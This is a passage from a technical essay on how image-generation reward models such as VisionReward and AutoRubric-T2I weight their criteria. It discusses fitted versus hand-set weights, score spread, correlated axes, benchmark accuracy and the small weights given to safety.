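| Dimension | Different questions | With a positive weight | Sum of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 1 | 1 | 2.354 |
| Composition | 13 | 8 | 1.266 |
| Quality | 13 | 7 | 0.411 |
| Fidelity | 25 | 9 | 0.489 |
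| Safety and emotion | 8 | 3 | 0.078 |

Of the 60 different questions, 28 have a positive weight, 27 have a weight of zero, and five serve only as masks. The team did not allow negative weights. An ordinary regression had produced some, even though yes was meant to be the better answer. Xu and colleagues attribute this to correlations among the answers. For instance, an image with exquisite details usually has no coarse ones. Once one question has a large weight, another may get a negative weight to correct for the overlap. The team's algorithm goes through the preference pairs, sets every negative weight to zero, and repeats this until the weights stop changing.

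This restriction makes sense for a reward. A negative weight on realistic details might slightly improve preference predictions, but it would also reward a generator trained on the score for making details unrealistic.

Five of the 18 sub-dimensions therefore have no influence on the score: object pairing, background, realism of details, and both sub-dimensions of lighting. A generator could make its details less realistic without losing reward, unless the change also affected the answer to another question.

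The next table shows ten of the questions. The correlation is Spearman's rank correlation (from −1 to 1) between the answer and human preference. Accuracy is the percentage of VisionReward's answers that match the annotators' on 1,209 images outside the training set.

| Question, in short | Accuracy | Correlation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows what the prompt asks for | – | 0.297 | 2.354 |
| Not empty | 99.67 | 0.205 | 0.583 |
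| Not monotonous | 77.01 | 0.271 | 0.211 |
| Main subject prominent | 86.27 | 0.210 | 0.131 |
| Not fragmented | 85.36 | 0.288 | 0.115 |
| Hands perfect | 90.18 | −0.015 | 0.072 |
| Not blurry | 88.92 | 0.284 | 0.065 |
| Not seriously harmful | 92.80 | 0.092 | 0.015 |
| Details not very coarse | 84.62 | 0.247 | 0.000 |
| Details realistic | 63.85 | 0.099 | 0.000 |

The alignment weight is larger than all the others combined, which add up to 2.244. But alignment correlates only slightly more strongly with preference than the absence of fragmentation, whose weight is twenty times smaller. Much of the gap in weight is probably due to scale. Two images for the same prompt either get the same answer to a yes/no question or differ by a full unit, while their VQAScores may differ by only 0.1. That difference adds 0.235 to the reward, about as much as not being monotonous. If VQAScore ran from 0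 to 100, its weight would be 0.024 and the reward would be the same.

Not being empty has a weight of 0.583, more than all the fidelity questions together. This weight affects a comparison only when one image is empty and the other isn't, which is probably rare. Because richness is split into four yes/no questions, each step up the scale has its own weight. Going from empty to monotonous adds 0.583, from monotonous to ordinary 0.211, from ordinary to rich 0.044, and from rich to very rich 0.056. People evidently dislike emptiness much more than they value abundance, which a single weight on a five-point scale could not have represented.

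The weight on perfect hands is positive, although its correlation with preference is very slightly negative. Xu and colleagues write that the answers correlate positively with preference, but seven of the 60 correlations in their table are negative. The other six questions with negative correlations concern beautiful backgrounds, faces and lighting, and very distinct lighting, and all have a weight of zero. None of the seven correlations is below −0.055, so they may be due to chance. Still, they suggest that the presence of beautiful light or a beautiful face does little to predict which image people will prefer.

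The safety weights are the most troubling. Two of the four safety questions have a weight of zero, and the other two have weights of 0.012 and 0.015. A completely safe image therefore scores just 0.027 higher than a very harmful one that is otherwise identical, which gives a predicted probability of 50.7% that people prefer the safe image. An advantage of 0.012 in VQAScore is enough to offset serious harm. People probably care more about safety than this. More than half of the regression pairs come from the HPSv2 data, whose collectors had filtered out sexual and violent prompts, so the regression had few examples that could support a larger weight.

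The 50.7% figure assumes that the published weights go with answers coded as 0 and 1. With +1 and −1, it would be 51.3%. At least some of the published scores seem to use +1 and −1, because Xu and colleagues report an average safety score of −0.008 for images from the generator SDXL, and weights of zero or more cannot produce a negative score from answers of 0 and 1. Under either coding, safety has little effect on VisionReward's score, as with the older single-score models, but VisionReward's table of weights lets a developer see this before training a generator.

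### How accurate the answers are

The weights are of little use if the VLM answers the questions incorrectly. Xu and colleagues tested it on 1,364 cases with 14 types of question. They merged neighbouring levels of the scales to make the questions more clear-cut. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. It omits alignment because VQAScore supplies that score.

| Model | Composition | Quality | Fidelity | Safety and emotion |
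|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisionReward | 78.8 | 81.1 | 80.9 | 83.9 |
| CogVLM2 before fine-tuning | 65.8 | 67.1 | 53.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4o | 73.1 | 62.7 | 61.9 | 70.1 |
| Gemini | 69.4 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 74.9 |

Fine-tuning improved CogVLM2 on every dimension, most of all on fidelity, where it gained almost 28 points. The comparison with GPT-4o and Gemini is less informative, because VisionReward had learned from about 98,000 examples how this group of annotators distinguished, say, an ordinary colour from a beautiful one. GPT-4o and Gemini were general VLMs from 2024 that had not been shown how these annotators made such distinctions.

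The VLM also rarely contradicts itself. If it says that an image is very clear, it should also say that the image is clear. Across the questions of a sub-dimension, its answers were consistent in 97.9% to 99.1% of cases, depending on the dimension. Consistency is no guarantee of accuracy, however, as the questions about hands show:

| Question about hands | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Are they perfect? | 90.18 |
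| Are they essentially correct? | 25.84 |
| Do they avoid obvious errors? | 37.98 |
| Do they avoid serious errors? | 77.26 |

On two of the four questions, the VLM did much worse than a coin toss. This pattern is what one would expect if its answers barely depended on the hands. Suppose it always answered no to the first question and yes to the other three. Its accuracy on the last three would then equal the share of images that meet each standard, which would have to rise as the standard becomes more lenient. It does rise, from 26% to 38% to 77%. About 10% of hands would be perfect, which also fits. Such a model would be perfectly consistent. This is only an inference from four numbers, but it would explain why three of the four questions ended up with a weight of zero, since the regression cannot use an answer that never changes, however much people care about hands.

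The 90% for perfect hands is also a reason to be cautious about the other high figures in the list of questions. The 1,209 test images may not have been evenly split between yes and no answers, so an accuracy of 92.8% on serious harm may be little better than a model would get by calling every image harmless.

### How well the score predicts preference

Xu and colleagues tested the full score on the HPDv2 test set and on their own benchmark, MonetBench. To build MonetBench, they collected 4,038 prompts from the three datasets that had supplied the annotated images. They sorted these prompts by content, such as people or animals, and by challenge, such as unreal scenes or fine detail. They then used ChatGLM, a language model, to generate 1,000 new prompts in similar proportions, and removed near-duplicates.

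Of the benchmark's prompts with a listed challenge, 187 concern unreal scenes and another 187 concern style, but counting, the position of objects, and writing in the image have only 23 each. A reward model could therefore be bad at counting with almost no effect on its benchmark score.

The preference test used 500 pairs of images generated by SDXL. Annotators rated each pair from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no preference, and the team averaged the ratings. The table gives the percentage of pairs for which each model's preference matched the human one.

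| Model | HPDv2 | MonetBench, counting ties | MonetBench, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 74.0 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| PickScore | 79.8 | 49.8 | 57.6 |
| HPSv2 | 83.3 | 48.4 | 55.6 |
| MPS | 83.5 | 44.2 | 50.7 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 38.9 | 52.7 |
| Gemini | 60.7 | 27.4 | 55.1 |
| VQAScore | 69.7 | 49.4 | 56.5 |
| VisionReward | 81.7 | 51.8 | 59.5 |

On HPDv2, VisionReward is 1.6 points behind HPSv2 and 1.8 points behind MPS, so splitting the judgement into 61 questions did not make it more accurate than a single learned score. HPSv2 had the advantage of being trained on many more comparisons from HPDv2, though 24,000 of VisionReward's regression pairs also came from that dataset.

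VisionReward scores highest on MonetBench, beating PickScore, the next best model, by 2.0 points with ties and 1.9 without. In 500 pairs, 1.9 points is about ten pairs. A single accuracy of 59.5% on 500 pairs has a 95% margin of error of about ±4.3 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 64%.

Because both models judged the same pairs, they can be compared more precisely using only the pairs on which they disagree. Suppose they disagree on 150 of the 500, with VisionReward right on 80 and PickScore right on 70. Two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven more than 40% of the time. For a lead of ten pairs to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, the models would have to disagree on fewer than 5% of pairs, which is implausible when each is wrong about 40% of the time. Leaving out ties shrinks the sample further. VisionReward's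 lead over PickScore is within sampling error, though its lead of almost nine points over MPS probably isn't.

All the scores on MonetBench are low, and MPS does no better than guessing. A likely reason is that both images in each pair come from the same generator. HPDv2 and the training data for MPS contain many pairs from different generators, where a model can do well by recognising the better generator. This doesn't help when SDXL made both images. Annotators may also disagree more on same-generator pairs.

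VQAScore is an especially useful comparison because VisionReward already uses it as the alignment answer. On HPDv2, the remaining questions and their weights raise accuracy from 69.7% to 81.7%. On MonetBench, the gain is 3.0 points without ties, or about 15 pairs. The checklist clearly helps to tell apart images of different overall quality, but the evidence that it helps with two images from the same generator is much weaker.

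An outside test gave a similar result. *Anthropogenic Regional Adaptation in Multimodal Vision-Language Model* (2026) compares four reward models on 500 image pairs with human ratings from SEA-VL, a Southeast Asian dataset. VisionReward agreed with the ratings more often than ImageReward, HPSv2 and UnifiedReward did, but its agreement was only 0.466, below the roughly 0.5 expected from guessing. This low figure is hard to interpret because the human ratings were averages over several categories and may not reflect overall preference. The team eventually used UnifiedReward, which was slightly less accurate but could process large batches of images much faster. VisionReward has to answer dozens of questions about every image, which is slow when a developer wants to score millions.

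### More questions and more pairs

Xu and colleagues found that accuracy improved considerably as they added more questions. They tested this on GenAI-Bench, a set of comparisons between short videos, using VisionReward's video version. That version has 64 questions in nine dimensions, which also cover motion, stability and physics. VisionReward does best on video. On 1,000 pairs of six-second videos from MonetBench, it agreed with people in 72.1% of cases without ties, compared with 62.5% for HPSv2, a lead well beyond sampling error. All four safety questions in the video version have a weight of zero.

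Accuracy also held up when the team removed the questions with the smallest weights. So a longer checklist seems to help because it is more likely to include the questions that matter, and many of the others can be dropped after the regression. The image weights fit this explanation, since 27 questions have a weight of zero.

The team also varied the number of preference pairs in the regression for images and measured accuracy on the HPDv2 test set.

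| Pairs | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76.5 | 77.6 | 80.3 | 80.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 | 81.2 | 81.3 |

With 100 pairs, the regression has fewer than two labels for each weight and can't estimate the weights well. It still reaches 76.5% accuracy, more than ImageReward does on this test set. Most of the accuracy must therefore come from the answers and the rule that a yes can never count against an image. Estimating the weights well adds about five points. A developer who wanted to fit the weights to a different group of people could come within about a point of the best result with only 500 comparisons.

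Increasing the training data from 4,000 pairs to the full 44,000 raises accuracy by only 0.4 points, to 81.7%. With 4,000 pairs, the regression has already found nearly the best weights for these questions, so the remaining errors have other causes. Some labels are unpredictable because people disagree, but this cannot explain all the errors, since HPSv2 and MPS reach more than 83% on the same test set. Some errors must also come from the VLM's wrong answers and from qualities that no question covers.

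Another possible cause is that the sum uses the same weights for every prompt. A yes to "Are the colors bright?" adds 0.076 whether the prompt asks for a carnival or a funeral. If people want bright colours in one and not in the other, the regression can only fit a compromise between the two. More pairs would make the estimate of that compromise more precise, but it would still be wrong for both prompts.

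The plateau alone does not show how much each of these causes contributes. A more flexible model, such as a small neural network, could be trained on the same answers to find out. If its accuracy also stopped at about 81%, the weighted sum would not be the limiting factor, and improvement would require better answers or better questions. If its accuracy rose when it also received the prompt as input, the fixed weights would be the limiting factor. Replacing the VLM's answers with human annotators' answers would show how much accuracy is lost to the VLM's mistakes about details such as hands and lighting.

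## What a weight expresses and how weights are set

Weights set the exchange rate between axes. If alignment has a weight of 2 and aesthetics a weight of 1, an image that loses one point of alignment must gain two points of aesthetics to keep the same reward. In general, a gain of $w_k/w_j$ points on axis $j$ offsets a loss of one point on axis $k$.

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JoyAI-Image*, published a set of weights that shows how this works. Their team at the Chinese retailer JD needed good pictures for the last stages of training a generator. Annotators gave each candidate picture 5, 4, 3 or 0 for three qualities. Aesthetics counted for 50%, information density (how much varied content the picture holds) for 30%, and style purity (how consistent its style is) for 20%. One point of aesthetics is therefore worth two and a half points of style purity. Four invented pictures get the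 same total:

| Picture | Aesthetics (50%) | Information density (30%) | Style purity (20%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4.0 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4.0 |

By the weighted sum alone, picture D would be as good as picture A, but it has a 0 for style purity. Annotators give that score when a picture mixes styles heavily or looks obviously AI-generated, and the scoring guide labels it "Eliminated". The label suggests that the team discarded such pictures whatever their total, but Song and colleagues don't explain how a 0 interacts with the weights.

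Only the ratios between weights affect which image ranks first. Doubling every weight leaves all rankings unchanged, although it moves a Bradley–Terry model's predicted probabilities further from 50%. The exchange rate between two axes is the same everywhere on their scales, unless the designers split an axis into several questions, as VisionReward does.

### The spread of the scores

The exchange rate applies to points, and a point can mean very different things on two scales. Suppose aesthetics scores have a standard deviation of 2, alignment scores have one of 0.1, and both axes have a weight of 1. An image that is one standard deviation better than average on aesthetics gains 2 points of reward. An image that is equally unusual on alignment gains 0.1. The weights are equal, but aesthetics has 20 times the influence. As a rule of thumb, the influence of an axis is its weight times its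 spread:

$$\text{influence}_k = |w_k| \cdot s_k,$$

where $s_k$ is the standard deviation of the scores on axis $k$.

When one image is better on aesthetics and another on alignment, the better-aligned image ranks first only about 3% of the time, assuming the two scores are independent and both follow a bell curve. The developer has in effect built an aesthetics reward, and alignment would need a weight of 20 to have as much influence as aesthetics.

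When Kao and colleagues trained generators on several rewards, HPSv3's scores varied widely among images, while PickScore's hardly varied. Adding those two scores with equal weights would mean training almost entirely on HPSv3.

A weight's influence depends on how much the scores vary among the images that the reward compares, which normally share a prompt. An alignment scorer might give about 0.9 to every image of a cat and about 0.3 to every image of a cat balancing three books on its head. Its scores vary a lot across the dataset but hardly at all within either prompt, so it has almost no effect on which image wins. This variation can also change during training. Once a generator spells nearly every word correctly, the spelling scores barely differ, and the same weight has less influence than at the start.

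Dividing each score by its standard deviation, as some reinforcement learning methods do, puts the axes on a common scale, but it is also a choice of weights. If 99% of images pass a yes/no question, the standard deviation of the answers is about 0.1, so dividing by it multiplies the penalty for each failure by about ten. That may be right for a question about serious harm, but it is probably wrong for one about a quirk that bothers nobody.

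### Correlated axes and unstable weights

Fitting the weights to preference pairs automatically adjusts for differences in scale, because the regression gives a larger weight to a score with a smaller spread. It handles correlated axes less well.

Suppose the difference in sharpness between the two images of a pair always equals the difference in fine detail. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 then give exactly the same predictions as 1 and 0, or as 1.5 and −0.5. The data determine the sum of the two weights but not how to divide it. Real axes are never perfectly correlated, so a regression does produce an answer, but an imprecise one. In ordinary linear regression, a correlation of 0.95 between two axes makes the standard error of each weight about 3.2 times what it would be for unrelated axes. Restoring the same precision takes roughly ten times as many pairs. Logistic regression behaves similarly.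 A slightly different sample of pairs can move most of the weight from one axis to the other, or make one of the weights negative, as happened in VisionReward's first regression.

This matters little if the weights are only used to predict preferences on similar images, since all three pairs predict equally well. It matters more when the weights are used to train a generator, because the generator can produce images with one quality but not another that went with it in the labelled data.

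Setting negative weights to zero, as Xu and colleagues did, stops a generator from earning reward by removing detail, but it doesn't determine how to divide the weight between the two axes. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 reward both qualities, but weights of 1 and 0 are also allowed and give the generator no reward for detail. The preference pairs don't determine which split is right, so a developer who cares about detail has to use other evidence or choose the weights by judgment.

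### When beauty pays for a missing object

In a weighted sum, a high enough score on one axis can make up for a fault on another, even a fault that people might regard as disqualifying. Suppose a prompt asks for a teapot and a cup, and the alignment score is the share of requested objects in the picture. A plain image of both objects scores 1.0 on alignment and 0.3 on aesthetics. A beautiful image of the teapot alone scores 0.5 on alignment and 0.9 on aesthetics. With a weight of 1 on each axis, the image without the cup scores higher, 1.4 to 1.3.

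A higher weight on alignment can prevent this, but it also magnifies errors in the alignment score. If aesthetics runs from 0 to 1, an alignment weight more than twice the aesthetics weight ensures that no gain in aesthetics can make up for getting the cup wrong. If a prompt lists ten objects, though, one missing object lowers alignment by only 0.1, so the alignment weight has to be more than ten times the aesthetics weight. At that ratio, an error of 0.05 in the alignment score counts as much as half the aesthetics scale, and the alignment scorer's mistakes would considerably affect what the generator learns.

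A single weight on prompt alignment has to penalize a missing object so heavily that no gain on another axis can make up for it, while still balancing small differences in alignment sensibly against the other axes. A veto or a gate, which can be added to the reward during reinforcement learning, handles the first requirement separately from the second. Whether that is an improvement depends on what people want. HPSv2's annotators were told to rank a well-made cat with the wrong ears above a blurred one, so for them image quality could outweigh that fault.

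### A compromise that no weights select

Some images can never win under a weighted sum, whatever the weights. Suppose a generator makes three images for a prompt, with these scores for aesthetics and alignment:

- Image A is beautiful and ignores the prompt: (1, 0).
- Image B is ugly and follows the prompt perfectly: (0, 1).
- Image C is a compromise: (0.45, 0.45).

No image dominates another, since each is worse than the others on some axis. Many people would still choose C, because it is the only one that is passable on both. Let the weights be $w$ and $1-w$, both positive. Then C scores

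$$0.45\,w + 0.45\,(1-w) = 0.45$$

for every choice of $w$, while A scores $w$ and B scores $1-w$. These two numbers add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more, and C always loses. On a graph with one axis of preference along each side, C lies below the straight line from A to B, and a weighted sum can only pick out points on or above that line. If C scored (0.55, 0.55) instead, it would win for any $w$ between 0.45 and 0.55.

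The sum is appropriate for averages over many images. A generator that produced A half the time and B the other half would average 0.5 on both axes, which is better than 0.45. But users look at one image at a time, and every image from this generator would fail completely on one axis.

The result depends on how the scores are scaled. If the developer takes the square root of each score before adding, C gets about 1.34 and the other two get 1, so C wins with equal weights. Graded yes/no questions can have a similar effect. Suppose reaching 0.4 on an axis earns 1 point and reaching 0.9 earns another 0.3. C then gets 2 points and each of the others gets 1.3. VisionReward's weights for richness follow this pattern. A long checklist can therefore express preferences that a sum of a few raw scores cannot, if its thresholds are well placed. Training only on pairs in which one image dominates the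 other would avoid weights here, but these three images would provide no training pairs.

### Weights set by hand

Developers of large generators often combine several rewards and choose the weights themselves. Shen, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *MammothModa2*, describe a model from ByteDance that both interprets and generates images. Its reinforcement learning stage uses what they call a "weighted fusion" of rewards:

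- HPSv3 predicts overall human preference.
- Aesthetic V2 rates how the image looks.
- A text-recognition reward compares the lettering in the image with the text requested.
- UnifiedReward rates overall quality.
- GenEval checks structured requirements such as the objects and their number, colour and position.
- Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a general VLM, rates the match with the prompt.

For image editing, Shen and colleagues add a seventh reward for how well the result follows the instruction, and they give more weight to this reward, lettering and alignment. They publish none of the weights and don't explain how they chose them or how much they raised them for editing. They also normalise and clip the combined reward, without giving details.

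The missing weights make the results harder to interpret. HPSv3, Aesthetic V2 and UnifiedReward all respond to how an image looks, so equal weights would count appearance about three times. GenEval is both a training reward and a benchmark, on which the finished model scores 0.87 out of 1. Without the weights, readers cannot tell how much of that score came from training on the benchmark's own criteria.

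Shen and colleagues show that combining rewards helps. When they trained the generator on the text-recognition reward alone, the lettering on an ambulance was easier to read after 20 to 40 steps, but by steps 80 to 100 the generator had enlarged the lettered panel to an unrealistic size and distorted the scene. Training on HPSv3 alone produced overly intricate pictures. Training on the combination kept the ambulance realistic and the words correctly spelled. This is good evidence against relying on a single reward, though it comes mostly from example images. The comparison includes only one combination of rewards, so it provides no evidence about how to weight them.

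JoyAI-Image's reinforcement learning stage uses at least two rewards, one for aesthetics and one for alignment with the prompt. Song and colleagues write that combining them makes training more balanced. In describing this stage, they don't name the reward models, give their weights or explain how the scores are combined, and their formula for the advantage contains a single reward $R$. For data selection, by contrast, they published the percentages and described every score level, so readers can work out how much of one quality the team was willing to trade for another.

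Hand-set weights can therefore be fully disclosed, but these two reports disclose very little about the reward itself. OneReward, by Gong and colleagues, fully specifies its weighting as an equal average, but equal weights are no more neutral than others when the scores have different spreads.

### AutoRubric-T2I: learning the rules and the weights together

AutoRubric-T2I, which Kao and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles released in May 2026, learns its weights from preference pairs as VisionReward does, but it also learns which questions to ask. People wrote VisionReward's 61 questions in advance, whereas in AutoRubric-T2I a VLM generates written rules and a regression selects which of them to keep.

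1. The team selects 256 preference pairs, either from the data behind HPSv3 or from Pick-a-Pic. An existing reward model helps to find pairs with a clear preference, and the team groups similar prompts together to get a varied selection.
2. Gemini 3 Flash receives each prompt, both images and the human choice. It explains why the annotator might have preferred the winner and turns the explanation into general rules.
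3. A second VLM, usually Qwen3-VL-8B, looks at one image at a time and judges whether it satisfies a rule. The score $s_j$ is the probability that the VLM assigns to the answer "yes", so it can be anywhere between 0 and 1.
4. Logistic regression gives each rule a weight. Up to 20 rules with the largest positive weights remain.
5. The team picks 16 pairs that the weighted rules rank wrongly. Gemini diagnoses what the current rules miss and proposes new ones, and the procedure returns to step 3.

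This runs for ten rounds, and the team keeps the set of rules that does best on separate validation pairs. The team drops a pair that has come up more than four times, since its label may be noise.

The regression in step 4 minimises

$$\lambda \sum_j |w_j| \;-\; \sum_{i} \log \sigma\Big(\sum_j w_j\,\big[s_j(x_i^w) - s_j(x_i^l)\big]\Big),$$

where $x_i^w$ and $x_i^l$ are the winner and loser of pair $i$. The second part is the usual logistic loss. The first part, called an L1 penalty, charges $\lambda$ for every unit of weight. A rule gets a weight only if it improves the predictions by more than the charge. Weak rules, and rules that mostly repeat another one, end up at exactly zero. This is how the regression prunes a long list of candidates with so little data.

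The main test of accuracy is the text-to-image part of MMRB2, a benchmark of 1,000 expert-labelled pairs. Kao and colleagues also used the test sets of PickScore and HPSv3, which resemble the data their own pairs came from. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly.

| Scorer | MMRB2 | PickScore test set | HPSv3 test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 59.4 | 67.3 | 74.0 |
| UnifiedReward | 59.8 | 68.8 | 65.8 |
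| Qwen3-VL-8B, shown both images | 59.4 | 62.2 | 60.4 |
| AutoRubric-T2I with Qwen3-VL-8B, HPSv3 pairs | 62.5 | 61.7 | 63.9 |
| AutoRubric-T2I with Qwen3-VL-8B, Pick-a-Pic pairs | 62.4 | 63.2 | 61.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, shown both images | 70.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| AutoRubric-T2I with Gemini 3 Flash, HPSv3 pairs | 70.8 | 69.0 | 70.0 |
| AutoRubric-T2I with Gemini 3 Flash, Pick-a-Pic pairs | 71.4 | 70.3 | 66.8 |

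With the small VLM, AutoRubric-T2I beats UnifiedReward by 2.7 points and HPSv3 by 3.1 on MMRB2. A lead of 2.7 points on 1,000 pairs is 27 pairs, which would be statistically significant only if the two scorers disagreed on fewer than about 190. Scorers that are each wrong on about 40% of pairs probably disagree on many more. The fine-tuned models are clearly ahead on the other two test sets, and HPSv3 leads by ten points on its own test set. AutoRubric-T2I still gets impressively close with 256 pairs to models trained on vastly more, although the reward model that helped select those pairs will have needed training data too.

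The choice of VLM matters much more than the rules. Replacing Qwen3-VL-8B with Gemini 3 Flash adds about eight or nine points on MMRB2, and Gemini does almost as well when it compares the two images without rules. The rules help more when the model scores images one at a time, which reinforcement learning requires. Without them, Qwen3-VL-8B gives so many tied scores that it picks the right image in 26.5% of MMRB2 pairs, or 58.0% if a tie counts as half. Gemini reaches 62.1% on the same basis.

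Kao and colleagues also measured how much each part of the method contributes. They started from AutoRule, an earlier method for text that gives every rule the same weight. With rules from HPSv3 pairs, AutoRule scored 59.1% on MMRB2. Fitting the weights without restricting their sign raised this to 59.2%, and allowing only positive weights raised it to 60.1%. Better starting pairs and new rules from misranked pairs account for most of the remaining rise to 62.5%. With Pick-a-Pic pairs, the corresponding scores are 56.4%, 56.8%, 58.2% and 62.4%. In both cases, selecting and weighting the rules produced less than a third of the improvement, and finding better rules produced the rest.

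The gain from excluding negative weights is consistent with the earlier argument about correlated axes. Excluding them cannot improve the fit to the 256 training pairs, so if accuracy on new pairs improves, some of the negative weights were probably noise.

**Results as a training reward.** The team trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO and changed only the reward. Qwen3-VL-8B judged the images. TIIF and UniGenBench++ both measure how well a generator follows prompts, and each has a short-prompt and a long-prompt version.

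| Reward | TIIF, short | TIIF, long | UniGenBench++, short | UniGenBench++, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 65.3 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 64.0 |
| HPSv3 | 68.8 | 64.3 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
| AutoRule, HPSv3 pairs | 69.1 | 67.2 | 62.1 | 66.3 |
| AutoRubric-T2I, HPSv3 pairs | 71.6 | 67.9 | 62.7 | 66.9 |
| PickScore | 68.3 | 66.1 | 61.0 | 64.4 |
| AutoRule, Pick-a-Pic pairs | 68.3 | 65.3 | 62.0 | 65.8 |
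| AutoRubric-T2I, Pick-a-Pic pairs | 70.8 | 69.0 | 62.4 | 67.7 |

AutoRubric-T2I gives the best result in every column. Training on HPSv3 made the generator worse than the original on UniGenBench++. AutoRubric-T2I avoided this even when it used pairs from the same data, but so did equally weighted rules, and in three of the four columns AutoRule with HPSv3 pairs comes within 0.7 points of AutoRubric-T2I. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from having written rules at all. The gains are uneven. With rules from HPSv3 pairs, the score for relations between objects on TIIF's long prompts fell from 73.5 to 69.8.

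These benchmarks test prompt following, not whether the images also look better. To test both, 30 graduate students chose the best of four images for each of 20 prompts, considering how good each image looked and how well it matched the prompt. They chose AutoRubric-T2I's image 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The reported margin of error, about four points either way, is too narrow because it was calculated as if all 600 choices were independent, when they came from only 20 prompts.

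The reward is slow to compute because each image needs 20 passes through the VLM. Training on 10,000 prompts with four images each takes 800,000 passes.

### What the fitted rules reveal

Kao and colleagues publish the final rules with their weights. These are some of the rules for Qwen3-VL-8B with HPSv3 pairs:

| Rule, in short | Weight |
|---|---|
| Realistic and sophisticated lighting, colours and atmosphere | 1.522 |
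| A coherent subject rather than a chaotic composition | 1.322 |
| A sharp, high-resolution image with fine detail | 1.047 |
| Composition and atmosphere before correct lettering or object counts, if the image looks much better | 0.765 |
| All requested objects present | 0.502 |
| All primary subjects present | 0.099 |
| No requested object left out for the sake of an appealing scene | 0.022 |

The fourth rule allows beauty to make up for a wrong number of objects. It has about 36 times the weight of the last rule, which forbids something very similar. A single-score model would not have shown a developer the trade-offs in its training labels this explicitly.

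Still, the rules are harder to interpret than to read. The fourth describes a priority between two images, but the VLM judges one image at a time, and it isn't clear what would make a single image satisfy the rule. The generator trained on these rules got better at following prompts overall, which would have been hard to predict from the table. Several rules also overlap. Besides the rule about sharpness, a rule with a weight of 0.837 covers a minimum technical standard, including high resolution, so sharpness counts for more than the weight in any single row.

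The rules for a larger VLM, Qwen3-VL-32B, with Pick-a-Pic pairs look odder still. The heaviest rule is about the texture of well-known objects, such as the brushed steel of a DeLorean car, and the next is about glass sculptures. The VLM is instructed to answer yes when a rule mentions something the prompt didn't ask for, so the glass rule should score both images the same in almost every comparison. Few of the 256 pairs can have involved glass sculptures, so the rule's weight of 1.697 either rests on a handful of pairs or reflects small differences in the VLM's probabilities on unrelated images, and neither would mean that people care more about glass than about anatomy.

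### Choosing between hand-set and fitted weights

A hand-set weight is a value judgement that others can inspect and dispute if the developer publishes it along with the spread of the scores. Anyone who thinks style purity deserves more than 20% can dispute that with JD's team, but nobody can do this with MammothModa2's reward. However, hand-set weights have no built-in check against what people prefer, and a developer who overlooks a difference in scale may set an exchange rate between axes that nobody intended.

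Fitted weights have that check, but they reproduce the trade-offs of the people who labelled the pairs, including any that came from their instructions. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, rules derived from HPSv3 pairs were 4.4 points more accurate than Gemini's own comparisons on HPSv3's test set but 1.3 points less accurate on PickScore's, so the regression had picked up something specific to HPSv3's labels.

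A small fitted weight may mean that people don't care about the quality, but it may also mean that the VLM is bad at detecting it, that the images in the pairs rarely differed on it, or that another question already covers it. VisionReward's near-zero weights for safety, for example, are not evidence that people care little about safety.

Different sets of weights can predict human preferences with similar accuracy. With weights fitted to 200 preference pairs, VisionReward was only about four points less accurate than with weights fitted to all 44,000. In Kao and colleagues' comparison, selecting and weighting AutoRule's rules added less than two points on MMRB2 over giving them equal weights. This suggests that developers can often change a fitted weight without making the reward model much worse at predicting preferences. Raising the weight on serious harm, for example, would change hardly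 any rankings in a test set with few harmful images, but it could change what a generator learns from prompts that invite such images. Regression is a reasonable way to set the weights for lighting or colour, where labels are plentiful and little is at stake, but developers have better reason to set the safety weight by hand and publish it.

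## Whether separately fitted weights prevent end-to-end training

End-to-end training adjusts all parts of a system together from one final objective. VisionReward instead trains the VLM to answer questions, freezes it, and only then fits the weights to preference pairs. This could limit the reward model's accuracy, since preference labels never correct the VLM's answers. It could also limit the training of the generator, since a yes/no answer provides no gradient to train it with. A reward model can have either problem without the other.

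Both objections are inferences from how VisionReward works. Xu and colleagues mention neither, and the limitations they list concern long videos and dependence on the underlying VLM. *Joint Reward Modeling* (Yang, Long and colleagues, 2026) makes a related complaint about generative reward models, which write out an assessment of each image. It argues that these models learn to reproduce assessment texts rather than to rank images as people do, and that writing a text for every image slows down reinforcement learning. The complaint only partly applies to VisionReward, which answers yes-or-no questions and fits its weights to human rankings.

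### Preference labels that stop at the weights

The argument about the reward model has three premises: the VLM gets some answers wrong; preference labels contain information about these errors, because wrong answers lead to wrong predictions; and the regression can respond only by changing a question's weight, which affects every image. If they hold, the reward model would be less accurate than one that also trains the VLM on preference labels.

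The premises are true. The VLM was right only 26% of the time about whether hands were essentially correct, and the regression could at most set that question's weight to zero. The conclusion is less certain, because a preference label is weak evidence of which answer was wrong.

Suppose developers replaced each yes or no with the VLM's probability of "yes", $p_i$, and trained the VLM on preference pairs as well. If people preferred $A$ to $B$ and the model gave this choice a probability of $\hat{p}$, the gradients of the logistic loss would be

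$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial p_i(A)} = -(1-\hat{p})\,w_i, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial p_i(B)} = (1-\hat{p})\,w_i.$$

Training moves against the gradient, so each label would push every answer about the winner towards yes and every answer about the loser towards no. In the earlier example with invented weights, $A$ had beautiful colours and faulty hands, $B$ had correct hands, and the model gave $A$ a 57% chance of winning. If people chose $A$, the label would push the answer about its hands towards yes with a strength of 0.43 × 0.5, or about 0.22, even though the correct answer was no. Some of these errors would cancel out over many pairs. But if attractive images often had bad hands, the answer about hands would gradually become another measure of attractiveness.

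The push is also proportional to the weight, so a question with a weight of zero would get no correction unless its weight rose first. Three of the four questions about hands have a weight of zero.

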